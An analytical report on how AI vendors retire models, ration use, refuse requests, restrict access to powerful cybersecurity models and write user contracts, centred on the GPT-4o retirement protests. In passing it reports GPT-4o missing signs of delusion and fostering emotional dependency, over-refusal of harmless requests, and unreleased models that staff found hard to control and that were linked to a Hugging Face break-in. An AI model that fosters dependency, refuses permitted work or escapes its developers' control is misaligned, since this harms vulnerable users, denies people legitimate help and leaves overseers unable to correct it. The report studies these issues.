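On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days' notice is hardly "plenty". The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said it had since used what it learned from them in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It added that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people used.

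The 0.1 percent of daily users who chose GPT-4o probably amounted to several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Only paying customers could choose the model, which excluded most users. If half a million people chose it each day, they made up nearly 1 percent of the roughly 59 million individual subscribers and paying business users that OpenAI reported for February. They were a small minority by either count. But OpenAI had limited the model to paying customers and had begun answering some GPT-4o users' messages with other models, and both steps probably lowered the share it cited.

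The notice did not cite danger as a reason, although others had done so for months. In August 2025 OpenAI had conceded that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It also presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy reliance, as Wu notes. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

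OpenAI went on selling GPT-4o to developers, so neither cost nor danger fully explains its decision to withdraw the model from ChatGPT. A translation tool built on GPT-4o exposes fewer lonely people to the model than ChatGPT did, so OpenAI could judge the API less risky without contradicting itself, but it was evidently able to keep the model running. It also gave organisations more time than individuals. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

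### What the protesters said they had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest. She collected 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and marked which of ten themes, if any, it contained. About 13 percent of posts showed dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, about 27 percent showed emotional attachment, and about 6 percent showed both. Most posts fitted none of the ten themes.

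One user described losing GPT-4o without warning as "a huge blow to business". Others mourned a companion they knew by name. One of them saw the ChatGPT website as only the place to meet a companion called Rui, and said that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

Lai then asked what turned private grievances into a demand for rights. She searched the posts for words and phrases about lost choice, and separately for those about rights, consent or a say in decisions. Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9 percent of the others, a ratio of 1.85 (95 percent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Mentions of lost choice had no clear link with the language of grief and friendship. Lai reads this as a sign of what psychologists call reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that someone has taken away.

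The result rests on few posts, since Lai's percentages imply that only 83 mentioned lost choice. The link comes almost entirely from the 31 that used the most coercive words, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also used rights language. About 13 percent of the other 52 used rights language, no higher than the rate in posts that never mentioned choice. Lai acknowledges that the word lists missed many relevant posts, and people who write "forced" may simply be more likely to write "rights". She calls the pattern an association and the higher rate among posts with the most coercive words suggestive, which seems right.

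Ten accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts in her sample, and people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag. English posts alone may also give a misleading picture of users' attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts but 38 percent of the English ones.

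Wu followed the campaign for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts according to written rules, and 57,419 were clear enough to classify. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o and 27,560 made a specific demand. The table shows the six most common reasons and demands. A post could count under more than one heading.

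| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts with a reason | Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% | OpenAI should explain and answer for its decisions | 46% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% | Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | Stop interfering with the model's behaviour, for example by routing | 21% |
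| No equivalent replacement | 28% | Let users choose a model and refuse a switch | 20% |
| Public interest and social ethics | 25% | Stop portraying users as deluded or addicted | 13% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |

Demands for an explanation were slightly more common than demands for the model's return. Only about 1 percent of posts with a demand asked for compensation or another specific remedy. Many campaigners also objected to having no part in the decision, and Wu notes that vendors decide when models change while users bear the effects. Her main conclusion is that a newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for people who relied on it.

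These percentages describe campaigners, not ChatGPT users in general. The average account posted almost ten times, so the most active people influence the percentages most. The sorting of posts also needs more checking. One person recoded the reasons given in 200 posts and agreed moderately well with the majority verdict of five language models, but Wu has not yet run the same tests on the demands. A gap as small as 46 versus 42 percent could disappear when she does.

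### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters thought GPT-4o's successors were colder. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote fourteen conversations of ten messages each, in which a user dealt with troubles such as panic attacks, grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The researchers ran each script five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model of the newer generation. Another language model scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

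| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at noticing danger and somewhat worse at withholding advice that should come from a professional. The result the researchers considered most critical for safety came from a script about a 17-year-old who self-harms. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

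That gap supports the case for routing people in crisis away from GPT-4o. The empathy result is weaker evidence against the protesters. All three models scored close to 9 out of 10, leaving little room for a difference. No human judged the replies, and the first author's company owns the scoring tool. Most subscribers also didn't receive GPT-5-mini in place of GPT-4o. The protesters may have meant something else by empathy, such as playfulness or a familiar turn of phrase. OpenAI accepted that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and adjusted later models to suit them. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent and that people remembered its best moments, but they didn't test that idea.

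### Why the protest worked only once

The second protest was louder than the first. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement in February, well above its August level, but OpenAI went ahead anyway. The volume of complaint therefore can't explain why the first protest succeeded.

Hirschman's account of exit and voice offers a better explanation. In August, people who had just lost a model they used every day complained, and some cancelled their subscriptions, in the week of a major launch that was already going badly. OpenAI could not know how many more would leave. Restoring GPT-4o was also easy, because OpenAI only had to put it back in a menu. By January, the company had six months of usage figures and knew that few people would have a reason to leave. The lawsuits had also made GPT-4o more of a liability. This explanation is inferred from the timing, because OpenAI has not published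 how many subscribers it lost in either month.

The terms of the first victory probably weakened the second campaign. Free users had no access left to defend, and subscribers who only needed time to adjust had already had it. The remaining users were the most attached, and they could not easily threaten to move to a rival. Lai found few stories in August of users moving elsewhere, and she argues that people who saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o could not imagine taking it to another service. Only 2.3 percent of the posts Wu classified were mainly about alternatives. The remaining users could stop paying, but there were too few of them for that to matter much to OpenAI.

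Users who protested won six more months of GPT-4o, a notice period and warmer successors, but no part in the decision to retire the model. On 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it said it had improved in response to the protest.

### What a small minority can claim

A vendor can't keep every model available, because each one occupies computers that could serve other people and needs engineers to maintain it. Altman said another old model, GPT-4.5, was limited to the most expensive individual plan because of the computing hardware it requires. If 0.1 percent of users could keep any model available indefinitely, everyone else would pay to maintain a growing number of old models.

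Charging a higher price could answer the objection about cost, since devoted users might pay for the model themselves, but it wouldn't address the risk. The people most attached to GPT-4o probably include some of those it could harm most, and a model that misses signs of delusion is especially dangerous to a deluded person who is sure it understands them. But several hundred thousand people chose GPT-4o each day, and nobody has shown that more than a few came to harm. Some users in Lai's study said, in effect, that it had helped them through depression. Those accounts are sincere but can't establish that the model helped more people than it hurt, and no study has measured either number.

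The minority's case for indefinite service is therefore weak, but its case for a careful ending is much stronger, because that costs little and the vendor helped create the need. Lai argues that a company that gives its product a companion's personality takes on duties when it ends the relationship. She suggests archives, optional access to old versions and ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new model. Naito recommends running the old and new models side by side for a short period. OpenAI offered none of this when it first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and one user wrote that they never got the chance to say goodbye. Paying users got the old model back alongside the new one only after the protest.

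### Notice periods and stored models

OpenAI has since given longer notice, though unevenly. In May 2026 it announced that o3 would leave ChatGPT after 90 days and GPT-4.5 after 30. In September it said that it planned to retire custom GPTs and move them to another format, and that it would give dates later. These notice periods are more useful than a general promise, but, legal requirements aside, the company sets each one itself and can make the next one shorter.

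Developers generally get more warning, but they can still lose work. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirmed that OpenAI shut off older versions of GPT-4 and o1 in the API on 23 October 2026. The full list had seventeen model names, including the first version of GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that it also covered fine-tuned models, which customers had trained further on their own examples. Those customers can't move their old models elsewhere and have to train replacements.

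OpenAI is due to remove the remaining GPT-4o models from its API on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns that add-ons for managing websites may depend on GPT-4o mini. A site owner who uses such an add-on may never have chosen an OpenAI model and may not know that OpenAI is about to withdraw it.

Companies almost never delete the models they retire. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) describes models that keep running behind the scenes after they are removed from an app, and at least one company that "interviews" its old models before storing them. Storing a model makes it possible to bring it back later, but doesn't help users in the meantime.

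Some GPT-4o campaigners now want a copy of the model. In October 2026, a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba asked OpenAI to publish its trained parameters under a suitable licence, without its training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI would then have no servers to run, and BlueBeba argued that a model too outdated to offer can hardly be too valuable to release. The proposal would let GPT-4o's users keep their own copy, as buyers of word processors always could, but OpenAI could no longer repair the model, route people in crisis away from it or withdraw it.

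## Limits: rationed use, refusals and capability kept from the public

Suppose a technician at a small clinic asks a chatbot to find the security flaws in the clinic's booking software, and gets nothing useful. There are four possible reasons. The model may not be good enough yet to find them. She may have used up her weekly allowance. The vendor may have trained the model to refuse requests that could help a hacker. Or the vendor may have a better model that would have found them, but let only selected organisations use it.

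A missed flaw is an error that the vendor would presumably fix if it knew how. The other three limits are choices that a vendor has to justify. Vendors ration use because computing power is scarce, refuse requests because the answer might hurt someone, and withhold capability because it could do great damage in the wrong hands. A good reason for one limit may not justify another, so a shortage of chips, for example, doesn't explain why a model refuses to write a murder scene.

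The technician could tell which limit she has met by finding out what removes it. She can get past a usage cap by waiting or paying more. She might get past a refusal by proving that she works for the clinic, if the vendor had a way to check. Joining a partner programme would give her access to the better model, but nothing she does will stop the model from making errors.

Without such a test, the limits are easy to confuse. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5.1 declines high-risk cybersecurity and life-science requests or hands them to one of the company's Claude Opus models. A user who didn't notice the handover could mistake a limit set by policy for a limit of Anthropic's technology.

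### Usage caps and price tiers

A subscription costs the same each month however much someone uses it, so vendors set usage caps. The caps matter most for agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which writes and edits software with little supervision and can use a lot of computing power on one task. The $20 Plus plan has a weekly allowance for Codex and usually a second, smaller one for each five-hour period.

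Users can pay for a larger allowance. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed a Pro plan that started at $100 a month, five times the price of Plus, and normally gave five times the Plus allowance. Users who run out can wait, buy credits or buy an immediate reset of their allowance. OpenAI also gives away some resets, including a few for referring new customers, according to its *How resets work in Codex*.

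On 12 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour usage cap for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers but kept the weekly one, according to *Has the 5-hour usage session been removed from Codex CLI?*, a discussion on the company's forum. A participant later posted that the cap would return the next day, and then that OpenAI had postponed its return. On 24 August Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT, announced that the cap would return for Plus subscribers the following day, after six weeks without it (9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*).

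According to Notebookcheck, Sottiaux gave two reasons for the five-hour cap: it spreads demand so that fewer people overload the servers at once, and some casual users had used up a week's allowance in a single long session. The first reason is sound, since a weekly cap doesn't stop everyone from working on Monday morning. The second is weaker, because a warning or an optional cap would protect careless users without restricting anyone else. Notebookcheck adds that upgrading to Pro removes the five-hour cap, so the cap also gives Plus subscribers a reason to spend more.

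The cap may even be hardest on some of the casual users it was supposed to help. If W is the weekly allowance, F the five-hour allowance and n the number of five-hour periods in which someone works, then:

most they can use in a week = the smaller of W and n × F

Suppose the allowance for each period (F) is a tenth of the weekly allowance (W). A freelancer who uses up two periods a day can use the full weekly allowance in five days. Someone who codes for an hour or two every evening has only seven periods a week and can never use more than 70 percent of it. One Plus subscriber in OpenAI's *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* wrote that the restored cap had cut their one to four hours after work to just under an hour, and that they expected to have some of the weekly allowance left over. This is one person's account, and OpenAI's actual ratio may not be a tenth.

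Rationing itself is hard to object to, since unlimited use for $20 a month would add to OpenAI's losses. Subscribers have a better case when they complain that their limits are hard to predict or see. In the forum discussion, one subscriber suspected that a hidden five-hour cap was blocking their work. Staff found that the weekly allowance had run out. The subscriber replied that Codex showed neither the size of that allowance nor which tasks had used it up. Showing those figures would take almost no computing power, so scarcity doesn't justify leaving them out.

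### Refusing harmless requests

A vendor usually can't tell why someone is asking, so a rule strict enough to stop hackers will also stop some honest technicians. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how many askers mean harm and how much difference an answer would make. A vendor that gave everyone's interests equal weight would refuse a type of request when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the share of askers who mean harm, H is the extra damage an answer would let each of them do, and B is the answer's value to each honest asker. If one asker in a thousand is a hacker and an answer is worth $50 to everyone else, refusing makes sense only if the answer would let each hacker do at least about $50,000 of extra damage. If hackers can find the same information in a public list of known flaws, the extra damage is close to zero and the refusal mostly inconveniences honest people.

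Vendors have reasons to depart from this rule by refusing too much or too little. A vendor loses at most a subscription when the technician gives up, but it may face a lawsuit and bad press when a hacker succeeds, which encourages it to refuse too much. However, the victims of an attack often can't trace it to a chatbot, which reduces the vendor's risk and encourages it to refuse too little.

Customers' complaints put pressure on vendors to reduce over-refusal. At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models, partly in response to critics who had found a model in the initial release "too keen to refuse" (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The problem evidently mattered to a company about to sell its shares to the public, but the criticism does not establish how many harmless requests the model had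 refused.

Researchers can measure over-refusal by writing requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and counting how many a model refuses. A test full of borderline cases will give a much higher refusal rate than ordinary conversations would. A low overall rate can also hide a high one for nurses or security staff, whose everyday work involves questions that sound dangerous. Checking for this would require comparing refusals across occupations in real conversations, which the vendor holds.

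Vendors could refuse fewer honest people if they knew who was asking. According to mythos.one, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, which Mythos 5.1 relaxes for defenders and researchers the company has vetted. Fable 5.1 might refuse the technician's question and Mythos 5.1 might answer it, solely because Anthropic had vetted her.

### Models for partners first

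Anthropic began this kind of selective access in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company explaining that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic wanted the organisations that maintain important software to find its flaws before attackers did.

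Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, and in June it invited about 150 more. That brought the total to roughly 200 organisations in over 15 countries, and each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

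By 1 September anyone could use Fable 5.1, but the Mythos models were still restricted. Even the vetted partners lost access at one point. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5 became unavailable, and that the company later restored it for a group of US organisations after the US government approved and lifted export controls.

OpenAI took a narrower approach with its Astra model. In August it slowed the release because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra broadly, but would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

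Google briefly withheld an entire model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from the public. It announced the model on 28 October 2026 and gave it first to selected cybersecurity teams. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the model beat Claude Opus 5.5 on an important index. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 59 and still listed no public API on 29 October, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. For a time, almost nobody could buy one of the strongest models in the world, although its price had been announced.

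That lasted 13 days. On 10 November, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the wider release. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it covered businesses, paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month. Danger may explain the first 13 days, but from then on Google was rationing the model by price. A criminal can afford $100, so danger can't explain why people on cheaper plans still had to wait.

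Early access to Carbon came through Google's Fairwind Program, which began on 2 September as a scheme for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*) and had more than 650 partners by late October (KIberblick, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists healthcare providers among its priorities, so the clinic might qualify, but Google runs background checks on applicants and requires phishing-resistant logins. Partners may give its special cybersecurity model only to their internal security teams, must track each employee's use, and may not share or resell access.

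Those conditions are sensible, but a clinic with one technician would struggle to meet them. It would also have to apply through its Google Cloud account team, and Google sends applicants who aren't Cloud customers to a page on how to become one. So a programme designed to protect the public also favours large organisations and brings business to Google.

### Stronger models inside the companies

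Some models aren't released even to selected partners. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future leading models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

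The sources are anonymous, but public events support their claims. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also notes that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Keeping such models from the public may therefore protect users from harm, even though it denies them a better tool.

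A model used only inside a company may never have been intended as a product. In August 2026 Anthropic described an internal model called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and which it had no plans to release. The company told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never means to sell. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

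Still, a vendor gains a competitive advantage by keeping a better model to itself. A start-up that sells coding tools built on Claude competes with Anthropic's own coding products, and Anthropic's engineers can use models that the start-up can't. That advantage grows with the quality of the internal models, even if Anthropic withholds them only for safety reasons.

Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and release too much, while critics of vendors worry that the profit motive leads vendors to release too little. Both fears are reasonable, because a vendor can make money from a powerful model by selling it or by being the only one to use it. Withholding a model also doesn't remove all of the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company is also responsible for how it trains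 and uses the model.

### The argument for structured access

The case for letting people use a model without giving them a copy predates these programmes. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, starts from the fact that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. Once a developer publishes the file, anyone can pass it on or retrain the model to remove its safety features.

Publishing only part of the file doesn't help much. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The file was useless to people until they found a substitute for that code, and then they had the whole chatbot. Shevlane concludes that no amount of partial information allows the good uses while preventing the bad ones.

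He prefers to keep the model on the developer's servers and give users limited access to it. The developer can then check who is using the model, monitor what they do, change the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. It can also cap the number of requests, which makes it harder for someone to train a copy of the model on its answers. A cap that looks like rationing may therefore also keep dangerous copies out of circulation and protect the vendor from competitors.

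Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI model that outside developers could use through an API with the company's approval. OpenAI was keen to stop them from building open-ended chatbots with it, although a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot. The restriction may not have been a pretext, since OpenAI had trained its models to behave better in the meantime, but it prevented developers who obeyed it from launching such a chatbot first.

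Critics of structured access object that it centralises power in unaccountable companies with a commercial interest in the decisions. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, as governments already do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. Shevlane also argues that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say in how others use it, so it isn't democratic in the sense of letting people decide together. The third reply is that wide access may mostly help those who already have power, such as employers, who can use AI to monitor staff who can't monitor them in return.

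Anyone who gives the first reply concedes much of the critics' point, because the vendor holds the power they object to until someone else sets the rules. The interruption of Mythos 5 shows that a government can step in. But in that case a group of American organisations regained access with Washington's approval, which does little to reassure users in other countries, such as a hospital in Brazil.

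Shevlane is right that publishing a model gives nobody a vote, but it does make users less dependent in Emerson's sense, since someone with a copy can run it without a vendor's permission. Shevlane's surveillance example also fits cybersecurity poorly. A tool that finds security flaws would be very useful to a small clinic and to a criminal, neither of whom has much official power. That strengthens the case for restricting such a tool and weakens the idea that the powerful would lose most from restriction or gain most from wide access.

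### Safety or profit

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is hard to judge because safety and commercial interest both explain it well. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them would be very useful to criminals, and the delay gave software makers time to repair their products. The restriction also helped Anthropic commercially by giving large customers something their smaller rivals lacked, making the model harder to copy, saving computing power and generating good publicity. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes a fortnight in which both companies published warnings about AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidential papers to go public.

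A vendor that profits from a restriction didn't necessarily impose it for profit. More useful evidence comes from cases where a profit motive would lead the vendor to act differently than another motive would.

The choice of partners is one piece of evidence about whether commercial interests shaped access to the model. A company that mainly wanted to hold back its rivals would probably not have given the model to Google, a direct competitor, and the Linux Foundation is not an obvious source of large revenue. But Amazon is both a launch partner and an investor in Anthropic. It would help to know which applicants Anthropic rejected. If well-qualified security teams that spent little with the company were accepted less often than big customers with similar records, commercial interests were probably influencing the selection.

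The restriction on Mythos Preview kept general improvements from the public as well as hacking skills. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. A vendor worried only about hacking should want to sell everything else the model can do, but Anthropic said it needed stronger safeguards before it could release models of this kind. It later sold Fable 5.1 to everyone with such safeguards, which is consistent with that explanation.

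The best test of Anthropic's motive for restricting Mythos may come when a rival publishes an open-weight model that is as good at hacking. Criminals could then download that model, so keeping Mythos from the public would prevent little harm. If Anthropic still kept the restriction, profit would become the more likely explanation.

On the evidence so far, Anthropic probably withheld the model at first mainly because of the danger. Commercial interests are more likely to have affected who got access. Internal forecasts could provide stronger evidence, especially if they showed that Anthropic expected to lose money by delaying the release and did so anyway.

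### When every vendor holds back

Customers of a vendor that restricts its models can try another vendor, unless all the leading vendors hold back together. Four chatbot subscribers alleged roughly this in a lawsuit on 18 September 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the United States. They claim that the four companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable.

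The suit relies mostly on public evidence. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. The suit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

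The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for an antitrust exemption. To win, they will probably need more evidence than four executives' public praise for the same idea, because rivals can share an opinion without having agreed to anything. They will also have trouble showing that a slowdown took place, because Google released Gemini 4 Argon to everyone on 13 October and announced the stronger Carbon 15 days later, as KIberblick notes.

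Amodei evidently saw some legal risk, since he asked the government in his essay for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

The suit points to a conflict between safety and users' bargaining power. A vendor that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that don't, so a slowdown might work only if all vendors agree to it. But that agreement would also leave customers with no better vendor to switch to. A law could limit every company at once without letting them set the terms, but President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption either.

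## Contracts and data: what users agree to give up

The four subscribers who sued in September want to represent other paying customers, but most Americans who pay for ChatGPT have agreed not to take part in that kind of suit. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users in the United States and most other countries, require customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Customers can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, but they have to read far enough into the terms to learn this.

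Terms of service give vendors power because the vendor writes them and the user can only accept them or leave. A company with a hundred million subscribers can't negotiate with each one, so a standard contract is unavoidable. Competition probably does little to keep the terms fair, because people compare chatbots by price and quality rather than by their arbitration clauses, so a vendor loses few customers by writing harsh terms.

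Contract terms matter more for generative AI than for older services because courts have mostly not decided who owns a machine's output, or who must pay when it copies someone's work. Until they do, the contract settles those questions between vendor and user.

### A survey of 100 contracts

The legal scholars John Newman and Andres Sawicki reviewed 100 contracts for generative AI services. They recorded what rights vendors take over users' material, who owns the output, who pays for copyright claims and how the two sides settle disputes. The table gives some of their results, as reported in *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*, an August 2026 column from Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation.

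| Term | Share of contracts |
|---|---|
| The vendor gets a licence to use customers' material | 84.9% |
| The vendor can pass that licence on to others | 63% |
| The vendor can use the material for any business purpose | 30.1% |
| The contract sets no limit on the vendor's use | 13.7% |
| The user pays if their use leads to a copyright claim against the vendor | 69.8% |
| The vendor can change the terms without the user's consent | 96% |
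| The vendor need not give meaningful notice of changes | 42% |

The four figures about licences probably describe only part of the sample of 100 contracts. One of them is 84.9 percent, which can't be a share of 100 contracts, and all four match counts out of 73 (62, 46, 22 and 10). The column doesn't name the products, and it counts each contract equally, so an obscure image generator has the same weight as ChatGPT.

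A vendor has to copy a photo to edit it, and it needs a licence from the owner to do that. The licence becomes a problem when it permits more than the task requires. A photographer who uploads a picture to have a stranger removed from the background may also have allowed the vendor to use it in advertising or pass it to another company.

Users gain less from owning the output than they might expect. About two-thirds of the contracts that address ownership name the user as the owner but let the vendor keep using the output. OpenAI assigns users all its rights in their output, "if any", warns that other people may receive similar output, and forbids users to build rival models with theirs. The words "if any" matter because a company can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist, and the law may not grant one for text that a machine wrote.

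Newman and Sawicki call users "copyright crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Suppose a baker asks an image generator for a logo, and the result closely resembles the work of a designer she has never heard of. If the designer sues the vendor, the baker may have to cover the vendor's costs, even though she can't see what went into the model. The vendor chose the training data and can filter the output. Newman and Sawicki want the law to make vendors responsible instead. That seems right for the baker, but less so for someone who deliberately asks for a copy of the designer's logo.

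OpenAI's consumer terms are milder than many in the survey. Only businesses and organisations have to cover OpenAI's costs, and OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of any change that materially harms users. Because so many people use ChatGPT, the survey may overstate how harsh the typical user's contract is.

### One vendor, different terms

OpenAI offers different terms to different customers. The next table compares its American consumer terms with its *Europe Terms of Use* and with an early version of its *Business Terms*, from about 2023.

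| | American consumers | European consumers | Businesses (about 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on their content | Yes, unless they opt out | Yes, unless they opt out | No |
| Quality of service | "As is" | Reasonable skill and care | Must match OpenAI's documentation |
| Losses OpenAI will cover | Up to $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | Foreseeable losses, and losses from OpenAI's breach of the terms | Up to 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
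| Disputes | Individual arbitration | Local courts | Individual arbitration |

OpenAI would owe an American on the $20 Plus plan at most $240. A freelancer who lost a $5,000 job because ChatGPT invented a figure might not get even that, since OpenAI also excludes liability for lost profits and tells users to check the output themselves. Some states don't allow such limits, and under the terms they apply only as far as the law permits.

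The ban on joint claims probably protects OpenAI more than the cap does. If a faulty update cost each of ten million subscribers one month's fee, together they would lose $200 million, but hardly anyone would spend a day in arbitration over $20. OpenAI does make individual claims easier in some ways. Customers can use a small claims court, hearings usually take place by video, and OpenAI won't seek its legal costs unless the claim is frivolous. When 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims, the arbitration service groups them in batches of up to 50, so ten million claims would still need at least 200,000 batches.

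European consumers use the same chatbot and can sue in their local courts, so OpenAI doesn't need the American terms to offer ChatGPT. They also get 14 days to cancel a new subscription for a partial refund. These rights don't extend to Europeans who use ChatGPT for business, who are subject to the American cap on damages and have to sue in California.

Larger customers get some protections that no individual gets. In its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, OpenAI promises to cover API and Enterprise customers if someone claims that the output infringes their intellectual property. The promise doesn't apply if, among other things, the customer should have known about the infringement, ignored the safety filters or altered the output. This divides the risk almost fairly between the baker and the person who wants a copy, and it shows that a vendor can carry the risk. But the baker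 would get this protection only by buying access as a developer or a large organisation. The clause for ChatGPT customers covers the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans and doesn't mention ChatGPT Business, which a small firm is more likely to buy.

OpenAI holds all customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including any purchases the agents make. Customers can give clear instructions and watch the agent's work, but only OpenAI can fix a model that ignores instructions.

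Emerson's theory explains most of this pattern, since a large customer can switch vendors if OpenAI insists on training on the customer's documents. But businesses don't get better terms on everything. The early business terms gave them only 14 days' notice of most price changes, while individual subscribers now get 30 days' notice of increases.

### How conversations become training data

A vendor that trains on conversations stores them, filters them and selects some as examples. It uses these to adjust the parameters of a later model so that the model answers similar requests better. OpenAI's terms allow this by default for both free users and subscribers, and anyone who objects has to find the setting and change it. Many people never change default settings, so the company that chooses the default largely decides how much data it gets.

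Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' chats by default. That month, it began asking users of Claude's free and individual paid plans to choose whether to allow it, with the switch already set to "on". It also extended storage from 30 days to five years for people who left the switch on. The changes didn't apply to business customers.

Opting out of training doesn't stop a vendor from storing conversations. OpenAI can still use them to run the service, enforce its rules and comply with the law. The law can also override a user's wish to delete them. In May 2025, a federal court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. That duty lasted until September.

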